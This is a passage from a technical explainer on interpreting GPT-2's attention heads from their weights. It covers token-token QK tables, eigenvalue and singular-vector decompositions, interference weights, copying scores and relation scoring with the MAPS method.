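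Some other evidence is consistent with this group. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* labels L0H1 and L0H5 as duplicate-token heads. An earlier study had listed L0H10 instead of L0H5, but L0H5 scored highest when the researchers repeated the measurement. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found a similar head in BERT's last layer that links identical tokens across the whole input, though they compared the heads' outputs, not their attention scores.

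The lists for L0H0, L0H2 and L0H8 were harder to interpret. The token " Aber" occurs almost only in "Abercrombie", a clothing retailer, and "Aberforth", a character in the Harry Potter books. For " Aber", L0H2 gives high scores to words that appear near either name, which could help predict which name is coming. The topics were clearer when reading from key to query: sport and coding for L0H0, fiction and geography for L0H2, and cars and drugs for L0H8.

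Small differences in spelling can change such a list. For "Convert" with a capital C, L0H0's scores pointed to little except PowerShell, a command language where that spelling is common. For "convert", the lists for L0H0 and L0H2 made more sense and pointed to chemistry and religion.

L0H11 has the least recognisable structure. Its highest row variance is about 100, for the query " Edition", and the next highest is about 50. When the query is " Edition", a key that scores one standard deviation above the average gets about 3.5 times the attention weight of an average key, compared with 2.4 times for the runner-up. The lower-case token " edition" ranks the keys in much the same order, but its scores are of ordinary size. The author thought that such an extreme outlier must be connected to the head's role, and noticed that most of the other high-variance queries come from gaming or fiction.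 He labelled L0H11 a context head for gaming, fiction and technology, as a best guess. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores pick out frequent pairs of adjacent tokens, and ranked L0H11 second only to L0H7. That result would fit word completion better than a context role.

### L0H9 and the weak negative correlation

L0H9 stood out for its average self-rank of 49,125 out of 50,257, meaning that on average only 1,132 keys score lower than the query token itself. This doesn't seem to mean that L0H9 attends to the opposite of the current token, since that should make its similarity correlation strongly negative, and it is only −0.18.

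The top keys explain the difference. For a place name, they are mostly other place names, but not ones from the same country or region. For a word from one fictional world, they come from other fictional worlds. The LessWrong post sorts all pairs of tokens by cosine similarity and finds that L0H9's score peaks at a similarity of about 0.5 and then drops sharply. Closely related tokens have higher similarities, such as 0.65 for " big" and " large" and 0.72 for " car" and " cars".

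The four-token example has the same rise and fall but exaggerates the effect of self-avoidance, because the query token is one of only four keys. In GPT-2 it is one of 50,257, so even an extremely low score for itself would barely change the correlation over the whole table. L0H9's −0.18 must therefore come mostly from pairs of different tokens. Its exact value depends on how many pairs are on each side of the peak and how steep the two sides are. Self-rank and the correlation measure nearly separate things, and only the curve shows how they are related.

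The author suggests that L0H9 helps determine how wide the current context is. If the current token is " Winnipeg" and the text has mentioned no distant places, the text may be a local news story. If " Tunis" appeared earlier, the subject is more likely to be worldwide. The lists and the curve are good evidence for which tokens L0H9 attends to, but the account of its purpose is a guess, as the author acknowledges.

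### Biases that cancel average preferences

The centred table can't show which keys a head prefers in general, because that depends on the column averages and the bias-token term. The LessWrong post reports that these two tended to have opposite signs in every head except L0H9, where they were uncorrelated.

The author explains the averages as largely a side effect. In the context heads, which keys are relevant depends almost entirely on the query, so a general preference would be unhelpful, and the bias removes most of it. A general preference for unfinished words is useful in the word-completing heads, so the bias should correct their averages only slightly. This explanation fits L0H3, L0H4 and L0H6 better than L0H7, where the bias is large enough to reverse the averages.

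The bias makes a moderate correction in the same-token heads. The author suggested that an earlier " Rasmussen" is more useful to find than an earlier " to", so a preference for names over common particles would put the head's unavoidable imprecision where it does the least harm. The centred table shows no such preference.

### Where judgement enters

The LessWrong author labelled every head in the layer, so there was no selection of heads within it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) made similar lists for the larger GPT-2 medium, using the matrices that determine what heads write. It examined the top 50 pairs of tokens and found heads whose pairs involved relations such as word parts, gender, geography and spelling. However, the researchers presented only a few of the model's 384 heads, which they chose by hand.

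Most of the post's lists come from the queries with the highest row variance, and a head might do something else for the tens of thousands of queries further down. Sorting by variance finds where a head is most discriminating, so the labels describe its strongest behaviour. The statistics don't measure how often that behaviour occurs in text, because they count every token equally, whether it is " the" or a fragment that hardly ever appears. The author deliberately avoided using text because patterns found there may come from the text rather than the model.

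Equal weighting gives rare tokens a large influence. GPT-2's rare tokens also tend to have embeddings with higher variance, so after LayerNorm the token embedding makes up a somewhat larger share of the combined token and position vector. This can modestly increase the row variance of rare queries, but it wouldn't explain a case like " Edition".

The most extreme cases are glitch tokens, which cause erratic output when a model receives them. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), these tokens were common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get their own entries, but too rare in the model's training text for it to learn useful embeddings. In GPT-2 their embeddings lie near the average of all the embeddings, so they point in nearly the same direction and have high cosine similarity even if the tokens have nothing in common. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens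 in Large Language Models*, found that such tokens also cluster together in Llama 2. Nearly all pairs with similarities above 0.85 were glitch tokens, so the LessWrong author disregarded that end of L0H9's curve.

Ordinary tokens have a milder version of this problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) notes that word embeddings share an average direction and a few other prominent directions that reflect frequency more than meaning. Two unrelated words can therefore have a similarity well above zero, unlike "red" and "dog" in the four-token example. A correlation with raw cosine similarity may partly measure whether a head matches common tokens with common ones and rare with rare. *Kronecker Embeddings* subtracts the average embedding before computing similarities, and doing the same here would be a sensible check on the −0.18 for L0H9.

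Someone then has to describe the top of a list, and people readily see patterns in such lists. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), annotators looked for patterns among the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT. They often disagreed about whether a set of sentences had a pattern, and some found patterns much more readily than others. A seemingly consistent pattern could also change when the sentences came from a different dataset. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that even a description that fits well may concern something the network doesn't use. They discuss sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate directions. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

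The objection also applies to attention heads, except that a list computed from weights covers the whole vocabulary and so doesn't depend on a dataset. A key's score is nearly a linear function of its embedding, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar scores. If one hockey term is at the top of a list, others will probably be near it, even if the QK matrix is filled with random numbers. Similarity among the keys is therefore weak evidence for a role. The relation between the query and its keys is much better evidence. " sap" and "Al" have little in common except that "iens" can follow either, and a random matrix would be very unlikely to rank them first and second out of 50,257 tokens.

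By this standard the word-completing and same-token labels are the most secure, because anyone can check whether two tokens form a word or are identical. The context labels depend more on the reader's judgment, since almost any word can be connected to sport or fiction. The post also has no lists from random matrices for comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns in general against relying only on the examples that activate a component most, partly because they show correlation, not causation. Confirming a label requires separate tests on text and interventions on the head.

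### How training writes associations into attention weights

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives an explanation, for the early part of training, of why a network trained only to predict the next token would store associations like those in the lists in a QK matrix. The paper analyses a simplified transformer with attention but no MLPs. Each layer has a single attention matrix W with one entry for each pair of tokens, which is the counterpart of a head's token-token table. The main result is that the weights at first stay close to formulas built from three statistics of the training text.

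The bigram mapping B records which tokens directly follow which:

B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i) / |V|

P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is the probability that token j follows it, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The second term makes each row sum to zero. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "red" has high values with "ball", "car" and "dress".

The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, relates tokens that tend to come after the same words, with more weight on frequent ones. For example, it links "happy" to "sad" and "excited". The context mapping, Φ, records which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token, so "fish" has high values with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

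The predicted attention matrix combines these mappings as follows:

1. Multiply the interchangeability mapping by the context mapping. The result gives each possible next token a score with each earlier token, based on how often the earlier token precedes words of the same kind.
2. In every training text, look up this score for each actual next token and every token before it, and subtract the average for that next token.
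3. Assign each score to the token just before the next token, since that is the query when the model makes the prediction.
4. Average over all the texts.

An entry is therefore large if the key helps predict what usually follows the query. In "A pond in the garden was filled with colorful fish", the model has to predict "fish" at the query "colorful". Because "pond" often precedes "fish", this text raises the entry for the query "colorful" and the key "pond", though the two words need not be similar.

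Attention learns these associations later than the other weights do. If all weights start at zero, the first step of training changes only the output matrix, which turns the final vector into predictions. The value matrix, which determines what attention passes on, starts to change at the second step and the attention matrix at the third. Until then, changing where the model attends can't affect its predictions, so there is nothing to push W in any direction. After s steps with learning rate η, which sets the size of each step,

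W ≈ [3·C(s, 4) + 2·C(s, 3)] η⁴ Q̄

where Q̄ is the matrix from the four steps above and C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from s. The expression is zero until s = 3. A similar result holds if the weights start as small random numbers, provided that s is not too large.

Im and colleagues tested this on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attention weights never fell below 0.999 in 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 for all the weights after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Guessing uniformly among 3,000 words gives a loss of about 8.01, so the model had learned a fair amount but was still far from fluent.

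The predicted part of the attention weights also had very little effect on the model's output. Removing it from one layer at a time raised the loss from 5.349 to between 5.350 and 5.361, whereas removing the corresponding part of a value matrix raised it to at least 6.19. The theory therefore accurately describes the attention pattern at a stage when it hardly affects predictions. Im and colleagues regard the pattern as a starting point for later training.

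They also examined Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with saved copies from throughout its training. They averaged the heads in each layer and compared the correlations between tokens, because the matrices are not directly comparable. The match was strong early in training, then gradually weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Individual heads diverged from each other at different rates. Heads specialised fastest in the middle of the three layers they examined for this.

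Among the groups in GPT-2's first layer, this theory best fits the context heads, whose top keys are words that indicate what a text is about. The theory doesn't explain why the same layer also contains heads for repeats and for split words, because the formula gives every layer the same matrix and the simplified model has no separate heads. The model also lacks learned embeddings, which shape GPT-2's tables as much as the QK matrix does. *Context Staircase* (2026) derives how attention changes the embeddings through the query, key and value vectors. In Pythia, the first layer was the only one whose attention weights did not closely match the prediction early in training.

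## Carrying the weight analysis past the first layer

From the second layer on, a head's input also includes the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. In the second layer, the vector at position i is

xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the sum of the first layer's head outputs and mᵢ is the output of its MLP. A table computed from raw embeddings leaves out both of these terms. The MLP is nonlinear, so one can't fold it into the QK matrix as one can with LayerNorm's constants, and aᵢ may depend on every earlier token.

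An analyst can still compute a token-token table for a later head if the head mainly uses information about each token by itself. The method replaces the raw embedding with an effective embedding, which is the token's vector after the early processing that the head's input has gone through. For a head in the second layer, the simplest version is

êₜ = eₜ + MLP₀(eₜ)

where MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP. Passing all 50,257 embeddings through the MLP one at a time gives a matrix Ê, and the new table is ÊWÊᵀ, where W is the head's QK matrix. The table is accurate only if position and earlier tokens make little difference to the head, which has to be checked for each head separately.

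### The inputs that matter to L1H5

The 2025 post on L1H5, the head in which "red" attends to "blue" but not to "red", includes such a check. It uses prompts made of shuffled words from hand-picked categories, such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24". The expected pattern is that each word attends to other words in its category but not to copies of itself. For each query, P is the share of attention on the expected words, and the head's score is the average of −log P. A head that puts all its attention on the expected words scores 0, and one that puts a fifth of it there scores about 1.6. L1H5 scored far lower than any other head in GPT-2 small.

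The author then used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, on each of the four components before L1H5. Replacing the position embeddings or the output of the first attention layer made almost no difference. Only the token embeddings and the first MLP mattered, which is the justification for using êₜ.

This evidence is stronger for whole words than for fragments. In a shuffled list of common words, the first layer's word-completing heads have almost nothing to complete. In ordinary text, the vector for "tarian" after "Liber" would include what those heads had added, which is missing from the effective embedding of "tarian" alone. The ablation also differs slightly from the formula. It replaces the attention output with its average, which the MLP still receives, whereas in the formula the MLP receives only the token embedding. Because the MLP is nonlinear, this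 difference could change its output.

The resulting table has high scores within categories and low scores on the diagonal. The top keys for "red" include "Green", "Blue" and "Yellow" in several spellings, but not "Red" or "RED". The author also used the table to cluster 3,000 common English tokens and found that "east" does not attend to "East" or "Eastern". L1H5 therefore avoids variants of the current word as well as exact copies.

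On average, the score peaks at a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and is lower for identical vectors. Most pairs have similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, so the peak is near the top of the usual range. L0H9's curve is similar and peaks near 0.5, but that figure comes from raw embeddings, so the two peaks aren't comparable.

The table doesn't explain L1H5's attention to the marker at the beginning of a text that contains no related word. The ablation score measures only attention to related words, so it can't show whether position matters for this fallback.

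### Symmetric and skew parts

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew part:

W = W_sym + W_skew
W_sym = (W + Wᵀ) / 2
W_skew = (W − Wᵀ) / 2

For the effective embeddings of two tokens, the symmetric part contributes the same amount to the score whichever token is the query, while the skew part's contribution changes sign when the tokens swap query and key roles. A head that links "iens" to an earlier " sap", but not " sap" to an earlier "iens", needs a skew part.

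The skew part adds nothing to a token's score with itself. The self-score xWxᵀ is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, xWᵀxᵀ. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so xW_skewxᵀ = 0. If a token gets a low score with itself, the symmetric part must be the reason.

In L1H5, the symmetric part alone reproduced both the high scores within categories and the low self-scores. The skew part had a negligible effect, even though its largest singular value, which measures how much it can stretch a vector, is 1.35, compared with 1.86 for the symmetric part. O'Desky measured the symmetric part's share of the total squared size of each head's matrix. This share is about one half for random weights. In each of 14 language models, between 76% and 99% of heads had a share above the random level.

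A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. If pᵢ are the eigenvectors, scaled to length one, and λᵢ are the corresponding eigenvalues, then

xW_symyᵀ = Σ λᵢ (x · pᵢ)(y · pᵢ)

For a token's score with itself, y = x, so

xW_symxᵀ = Σ λᵢ (x · pᵢ)²

Because the squares can't be negative, a positive eigenvalue can only raise a token's self-score, and a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The post's hypothesis was that L1H5 avoids the current token because its symmetric part has negative eigenvalues.

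Some negative eigenvalues are in fact necessary. Suppose "red" scores higher with "blue" than with itself, and "blue" scores higher with "red" than with itself. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(x − y)W_sym(x − y)ᵀ < 0

In terms of eigenvectors, this is

Σ λᵢ ((x − y) · pᵢ)² < 0

which is impossible if no eigenvalue is negative. The inequality also specifies what the embeddings must be like: the difference between "red" and "blue" has to lie mainly along directions with negative eigenvalues.

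### Rescaling the negative eigenvalues

To test the hypothesis, the author multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by a factor α of 1.1, 0 or −0.5, rebuilt the matrix and recomputed the scores. As α fell, tokens scored higher with themselves, while the high scores between related words remained.

An invented example with two directions shows how this works. The first direction has eigenvalue 1 and separates colours from animals. The second has eigenvalue −1 and separates members of the same category. Let "red" be (3, 2), "blue" (3, −2) and "dog" (−3, 2). With the original matrix, the score of "red" with itself is 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5, and its score with "blue" is 3 × 3 − 2 × (−2) = 13.

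| α | "red" with "red" | "red" with "blue" | "red" with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 13.4 | −13.4 |
| 1 (original) | 5 | 13 | −13 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| −0.5 | 11 | 7 | −7 |

At α = 0, the head's scores separate colours from animals but don't distinguish "red" from "blue". At α = −0.5, "red" scores highest with itself. "blue" scores well above "dog" throughout.

Reducing α can never lower a self-score in any head, because every term with a negative eigenvalue lowers the self-score or leaves it unchanged. The rise along the diagonal therefore confirms the algebra but shows little about what is special in L1H5. The algebra doesn't guarantee that the categories survive, so their survival is more informative. It suggests that L1H5 identifies a word's category largely through the positive directions. The test recomputed only the table of scores, so it doesn't show how the change would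 affect the model's predictions.

### Every head has negative eigenvalues

The post reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative and suggested that this was a structural basis for the behaviour. But nearly any QK matrix of this shape has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Let q₁ to q₆₄ be the columns of Q and k₁ to k₆₄ the columns of K. A token's self-score is the sum of 64 products:

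xWxᵀ = Σ (x · qᵣ)(x · kᵣ)

One can write any product as a difference of two squares, since ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Applying this to each term gives

xWxᵀ = ¼ Σ [x · (qᵣ + kᵣ)]² − ¼ Σ [x · (qᵣ − kᵣ)]²

There are 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the number of squares of each sign equals the number of eigenvalues of that sign, provided that the 128 directions are linearly independent. In 768 dimensions, they are independent unless there is an exact coincidence in the weights. For example, if Q and K were identical, every term would be a plain square and there would be no negative eigenvalues.

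O'Desky proved the general version and checked it on all 9,512 heads in the 14 models, including the 144 in GPT-2 small. Every head had equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. L1H5 therefore has 64 negative eigenvalues, 64 positive ones, and 640 equal to zero. The post's figure of 33 negative eigenvalues covers only the 64 largest in absolute value.

The sizes of the eigenvalues, unlike their signs, depend on training. In GPT-2 small, O'Desky found that the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 36.8% of heads, the negative outweigh the positive in 29.2%, and the two nearly balance in the rest. This balance could affect how strongly tokens attend to themselves in general, because the average self-score over random directions is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. Token embeddings aren't random directions, though, and O'Desky cautions that these measures alone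 aren't enough to identify what a head computes.

The two-direction example shows why. If the matrix stays the same, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, but "red" moves to (2, 3) and "blue" to (−2, 3), the two words now differ along the positive direction. "red" then scores higher with itself (−5) than with "blue" (−13).

To explain L1H5, one therefore has to show that words in the same category share components along its positive directions and differ along its negative ones. One could measure this by projecting differences such as "red" minus "blue" onto both sets of directions, then repeating the measurement in heads that do attend to copies. If the pattern were clearly stronger in L1H5, its arrangement of embeddings would explain the behaviour. The number of negative eigenvalues is the same in every head, so it can't be the explanation.

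### Singular vectors as candidate features

Effective embeddings become less useful deeper in the model, where more context has entered each vector. An alternative is to break up the QK matrix itself without first choosing a set of inputs. Singular value decomposition writes a head's score as

xWyᵀ = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(y · vₖ)

where the sum has 64 terms. The left singular vectors uₖ are perpendicular to one another, as are the right singular vectors vₖ, and each σₖ is a positive weight called a singular value. A term is large only when the query has a large component along uₖ and the key has one along vₖ. If these directions are features, meaning directions that stand for recognisable properties of the input, a term amounts to a rule such as "attend from a verb to a person's name".

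For a symmetric matrix, singular value decomposition is nearly the same as the eigenvector formula. Each uₖ is an eigenvector, and vₖ is the same vector, reversed if the eigenvalue is negative. Unlike the eigenvector formula, it also covers the skew part of a matrix, so it can describe rules that work in only one direction.

In an early analysis of GPT-2 medium, researchers found that many singular vectors of the OV and MLP matrices were readable when converted into lists of tokens. In the later layers, about 70% to 80% of the top 50 vectors gave lists with a clear theme. In one head, separate vectors corresponded to writing, recordings and newspapers. Random matrices also have singular vectors, but theirs produced no such themes. The researchers had no success with QK matrices, and suspected this was because attention scores often depend on syntax, which lists of tokens don't reveal.

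Text examples may work better than token lists here. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) automatically labelled the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. It generated a description of each vector, then checked how well the description predicted which passages activate the vector. The paper reports that the vectors give descriptions people can understand.

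Interpreting individual singular vectors requires caution for mathematical reasons. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two pairs of vectors together gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are merely close, a small change in the weights can mix the vectors thoroughly. A head also has only 64 pairs of singular vectors, with the vectors in each set at right angles to one another, while a model may use far more features than that, and those features need not be perpendicular.

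Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when a head's singular vectors should match the model's features. They built a toy model in which they could observe the features directly. It had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them, while an attention head learned to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, the head had one large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the query feature, and the right one matched the key feature.

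Their explanation is that training pushes the matrix to give a high score to the chosen pair and low scores to all others. If x₁ is the query feature and the columns of X are all the features that can occur in a query, the left singular vector of the trained matrix is proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

When features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along x₁. If some directions are more crowded than others, the inverse of XXᵀ tilts the vector away from the crowded ones. Franco and colleagues estimated how unevenly GPT-2's features are spread and gave the toy model's features a similar spread. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

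In a larger version of the toy model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 pairs, and each pair aligned with its own singular vectors. The features in these pairs became perpendicular to the others, which reduced reconstruction errors. When the head had to learn more pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the singular vectors with the smallest singular value. The head could then confuse features from different pairs.

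In a real language model nobody knows the true features in advance, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, only a few of the 64 terms should account for the attention. They examined 12 heads of Pythia-160M on a sentence about Simon and Andrew that the model should complete with "Andrew". For each head, they measured the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. One to four terms were typically enough to account for this difference. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the contributions were much less concentrated. In GPT-2, a few terms were also usually enough on 128 similar prompts.

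This is fairly good evidence that the singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but it doesn't show what those directions represent. Counting terms may also make a head look simpler than it is. If the contributions were 12, −9 and 1, the first term alone would exceed the total of 4, despite the large opposing term. Not every head in Pythia had a concentrated pattern, and the prompts all came from one task.

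The largest contributions in Pythia often came from some of the smallest singular values. A singular value measures how strongly a head responds to a direction when that direction is present, not how often or how strongly the direction appears in text. Labelling only the top few vectors of each head could therefore miss the vectors that determine its attention on a given sentence.

### Large weights that do no useful work

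The limited number of dimensions also prevents training from setting each entry in the token-token table separately. The Q and K matrices of one GPT-2 small head contain 98,304 weights, but its table has about 2.5 billion entries, or roughly 26,000 per weight. Raising the score for one useful pair of tokens therefore changes the scores of many other pairs, including some that never occur together.

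Researchers use the term "interference weights" for connections that arise in this way and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) demonstrates them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and four heads. The researchers multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and output logits, which produced about 331 million "virtual weights". About 105 million of these are entries in the heads' QK tables.

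The clearest example is in the direct path from the current token to the output, which doesn't involve attention. When the model has read all but the last letter of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the current token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights would see a strong association, but it can only make the predictions worse. The other paths usually outweigh it, so there was little pressure during training to remove it.

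The study measures each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities on real text. Helpfulness is the average increase in prediction error when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight had about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and the correct "E" second.

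A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. For an MLP feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were among the most helpful. Across the model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness increased the error by only about 0.01, from about 3.4. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

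Large weights can also cancel out. One feature responded to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs on the direct path came from positions. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly offset these inputs, so the total was roughly constant. The direct weights alone would have suggested that this was a position feature.

QK weights were generally less effective and less helpful than weights acting directly on the output, but the relation between size, effectiveness and helpfulness was similar. A high entry in a head's table is therefore a reason to look for a role, but it doesn't prove that the head has one. The entries linking colours in L1H5 have better support than most, because the head also attends between colours when they appear in prompts. A striking pair of rare tokens near the top of a sorted list may lack this support.

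Interference is a strong reason to follow a purely weight-based analysis, like the one in the layer 0 post, with one that uses text, since the weights alone can't show which pairs a model encounters. Even then, filtering can only remove so much. In a random sample of the tiny model's virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so removing every harmful or useless one would still leave far more connections than the model has parameters. Transformer Circuits Thread attributes this to the choice of units, and suggests that describing the same computation in units other than individual tokens might take many fewer weights.

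## Finding what a head writes once it has attended

Two heads can attend to the same token and push the model's prediction in opposite directions, so a label based on attention alone is incomplete. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences that mention two people, for example Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to the other person. The right continuation is " Mary". Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend from the last word back to the names and raise the logit of the name they attend to. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend back to the names but lower the logit. Wang and colleagues call the first three name movers and the other two negative name movers.

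The weights confirm the difference. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream vector at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the top five logits. It was for more than 95% of names in each name mover, and for less than 20% in an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head 12%.

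A label based on outputs can also be wrong if the test prompts are too narrow. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated experiments in which a prompt states a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and the model must then complete the same sentence. L10H7 and L11H10 make GPT-2 more likely to give the true answer, so an earlier study had called them factual recall heads. But when the prompt states the correct fact, strengthening these heads can suppress the correct answer too. Factual recall doesn't explain this second result, while general suppression of copying explains both.

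### The table from attended tokens to output tokens

The check on names uses a few rows of the head's full table from attended tokens to output logits:

T = Ê(VO)U

Ê holds the effective embeddings, or the plain embeddings for a head in the first layer. The diagonal contains each token's effect on its own logit when the head puts all its attention on that token. The final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, but this scales all of a head's effects at a position equally, so it doesn't change the order within a row.

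*Copy Suppression* tabulated how attending to each token through L10H7 changes every token's logit, and found that 84.70% of tokens are among the ten whose logits they lower most. If the order were random, this would be true of 0.02% of tokens. When L10H7 attended strongly to an earlier token in real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases, so the table is a good guide to how the head behaves in use.

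Entries off the diagonal can describe other roles. Elhage and colleagues found heads in a one-layer model that handle words that are tokenized differently depending on whether a space precedes them. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

Because heads add their outputs, one can also add their tables. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) computed the entries for capital letters in the table for L8H11, one of several heads in GPT-2 small that copy the initials of words into an acronym. The copying pattern was much clearer in the sum of these heads' tables than in L8H11's alone.

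### A copying score from eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number for how much a head copies, so they used the eigenvectors of T, each a weighted mixture of tokens. If an eigenvector's eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the tokens in it. A mixture might contain different capitalisations of one word, or set singular words against plural ones, so that words of each kind promote their own kind and suppress the other.

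The copying score is

Σ Re(λᵢ) / Σ |λᵢ|

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues and Re(λᵢ) is the real part of each. It equals 1 if every non-zero eigenvalue is a positive real number and −1 if every one is negative. A random matrix should score near zero, since it tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. QK matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues even after training, but that rule concerns their symmetric part and doesn't apply here.

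The eigenvalues are quick to calculate even though the table is large. Because of the head's bottleneck, at most 64 of them are non-zero, and these match the non-zero eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix OUÊV.

By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues were copying heads, which agreed with what they saw in the tables. They warn that a high score is strong evidence of copying but not proof. An invented table with two tokens shows why:

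| Attended token | Effect on "A" | Effect on "B" |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | −1 | 3 |
| "B" | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is the highest possible, yet attending to "A" lowers the logit of "A" and raises that of "B". The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3. A positive score therefore means that attending to a token raises its own logit on average, and large increases for a few tokens can outweigh decreases for the rest.

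A copying score can be correct and still mislead, as in a small transformer trained to predict Nietzsche's writings one character at a time. Of its 24 heads, L5H0 was the only clear candidate for a copying head, with a score of 0.615 against 0.35 for the next highest. On the diagonal of its table, which shows how strongly each character promotes itself, the quotation mark had the highest value. Attending to an opening bracket also raised the logit of the closing bracket. The head appeared to have learned to close quotations and brackets.

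L5H0's attention on test sentences didn't support this. The head mostly attended to whatever character had followed an earlier copy of the current one, as induction heads do to continue repeated sequences. Among brackets, it favoured the most recent, whether or not it still needed closing. A handful of test sentences is weak evidence about the head's full role, but it is enough to show that the OV table can contain a useful-looking rule that the head's attention doesn't apply in the right places.

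### Scoring a head on known relations

Copying is easy to summarise because the correct output is always the input token. For a relation such as country to capital, one needs a list of correct pairs. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that scores every head in a model against such lists, without running the model on any text:

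1. Collect pairs of tokens (s, t) that have the relation R, such as "France" and "Paris". Both words must be single tokens.
2. Compute the head's OV token table M.
3. For each pair, sort the row for s and check whether t is among the k highest entries.
4. Divide the number of pairs that pass by the total number of pairs.

The result is the relation score:

φ_R(M) = (1/|D_R|) Σ 1[t ∈ top-k(m_s)]

D_R is the set of pairs, m_s is the row for s, and the expression in brackets equals 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. Sorting −m_s instead finds heads that suppress the related word.

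For models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, including GPT-2, k is 10 for most relations. For Llama 3.1, which has about 130,000 tokens, k is 25, because a larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same word. Both values allow the top 0.02% of the vocabulary. Copying has a stricter limit, with k set to 1 or 3.

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. GPT-2's vocabulary contains 43 usable country-capital pairs, so a head qualifies with seven correct capitals. This threshold is lenient, and meeting it doesn't show what the head does with the other 36 countries.

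To justify the threshold, they made random matrices with the same average and spread of entries as the real OV matrices in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, a larger version of GPT-2 small, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the real heads.

Random matrices don't rule out every false match, however. A head that roughly copies its input will also promote the input's nearest neighbours, and " Paris" may be one of the nearest neighbours of " France". Such a head could pass the test for capitals without doing anything specific to them. A random matrix wouldn't produce these matches because its output doesn't resemble its input. Comparing each head with the identity matrix, which copies perfectly, would show how many matches come from closeness alone.

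MAPS covers 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as copying a word or giving its first letter), knowledge, linguistic and translation. In GPT-2 small, it identified all three name movers and both negative name movers. It also found 21 other heads that copy names, six of which Wang and colleagues had described as backups that take over when the name movers are missing.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

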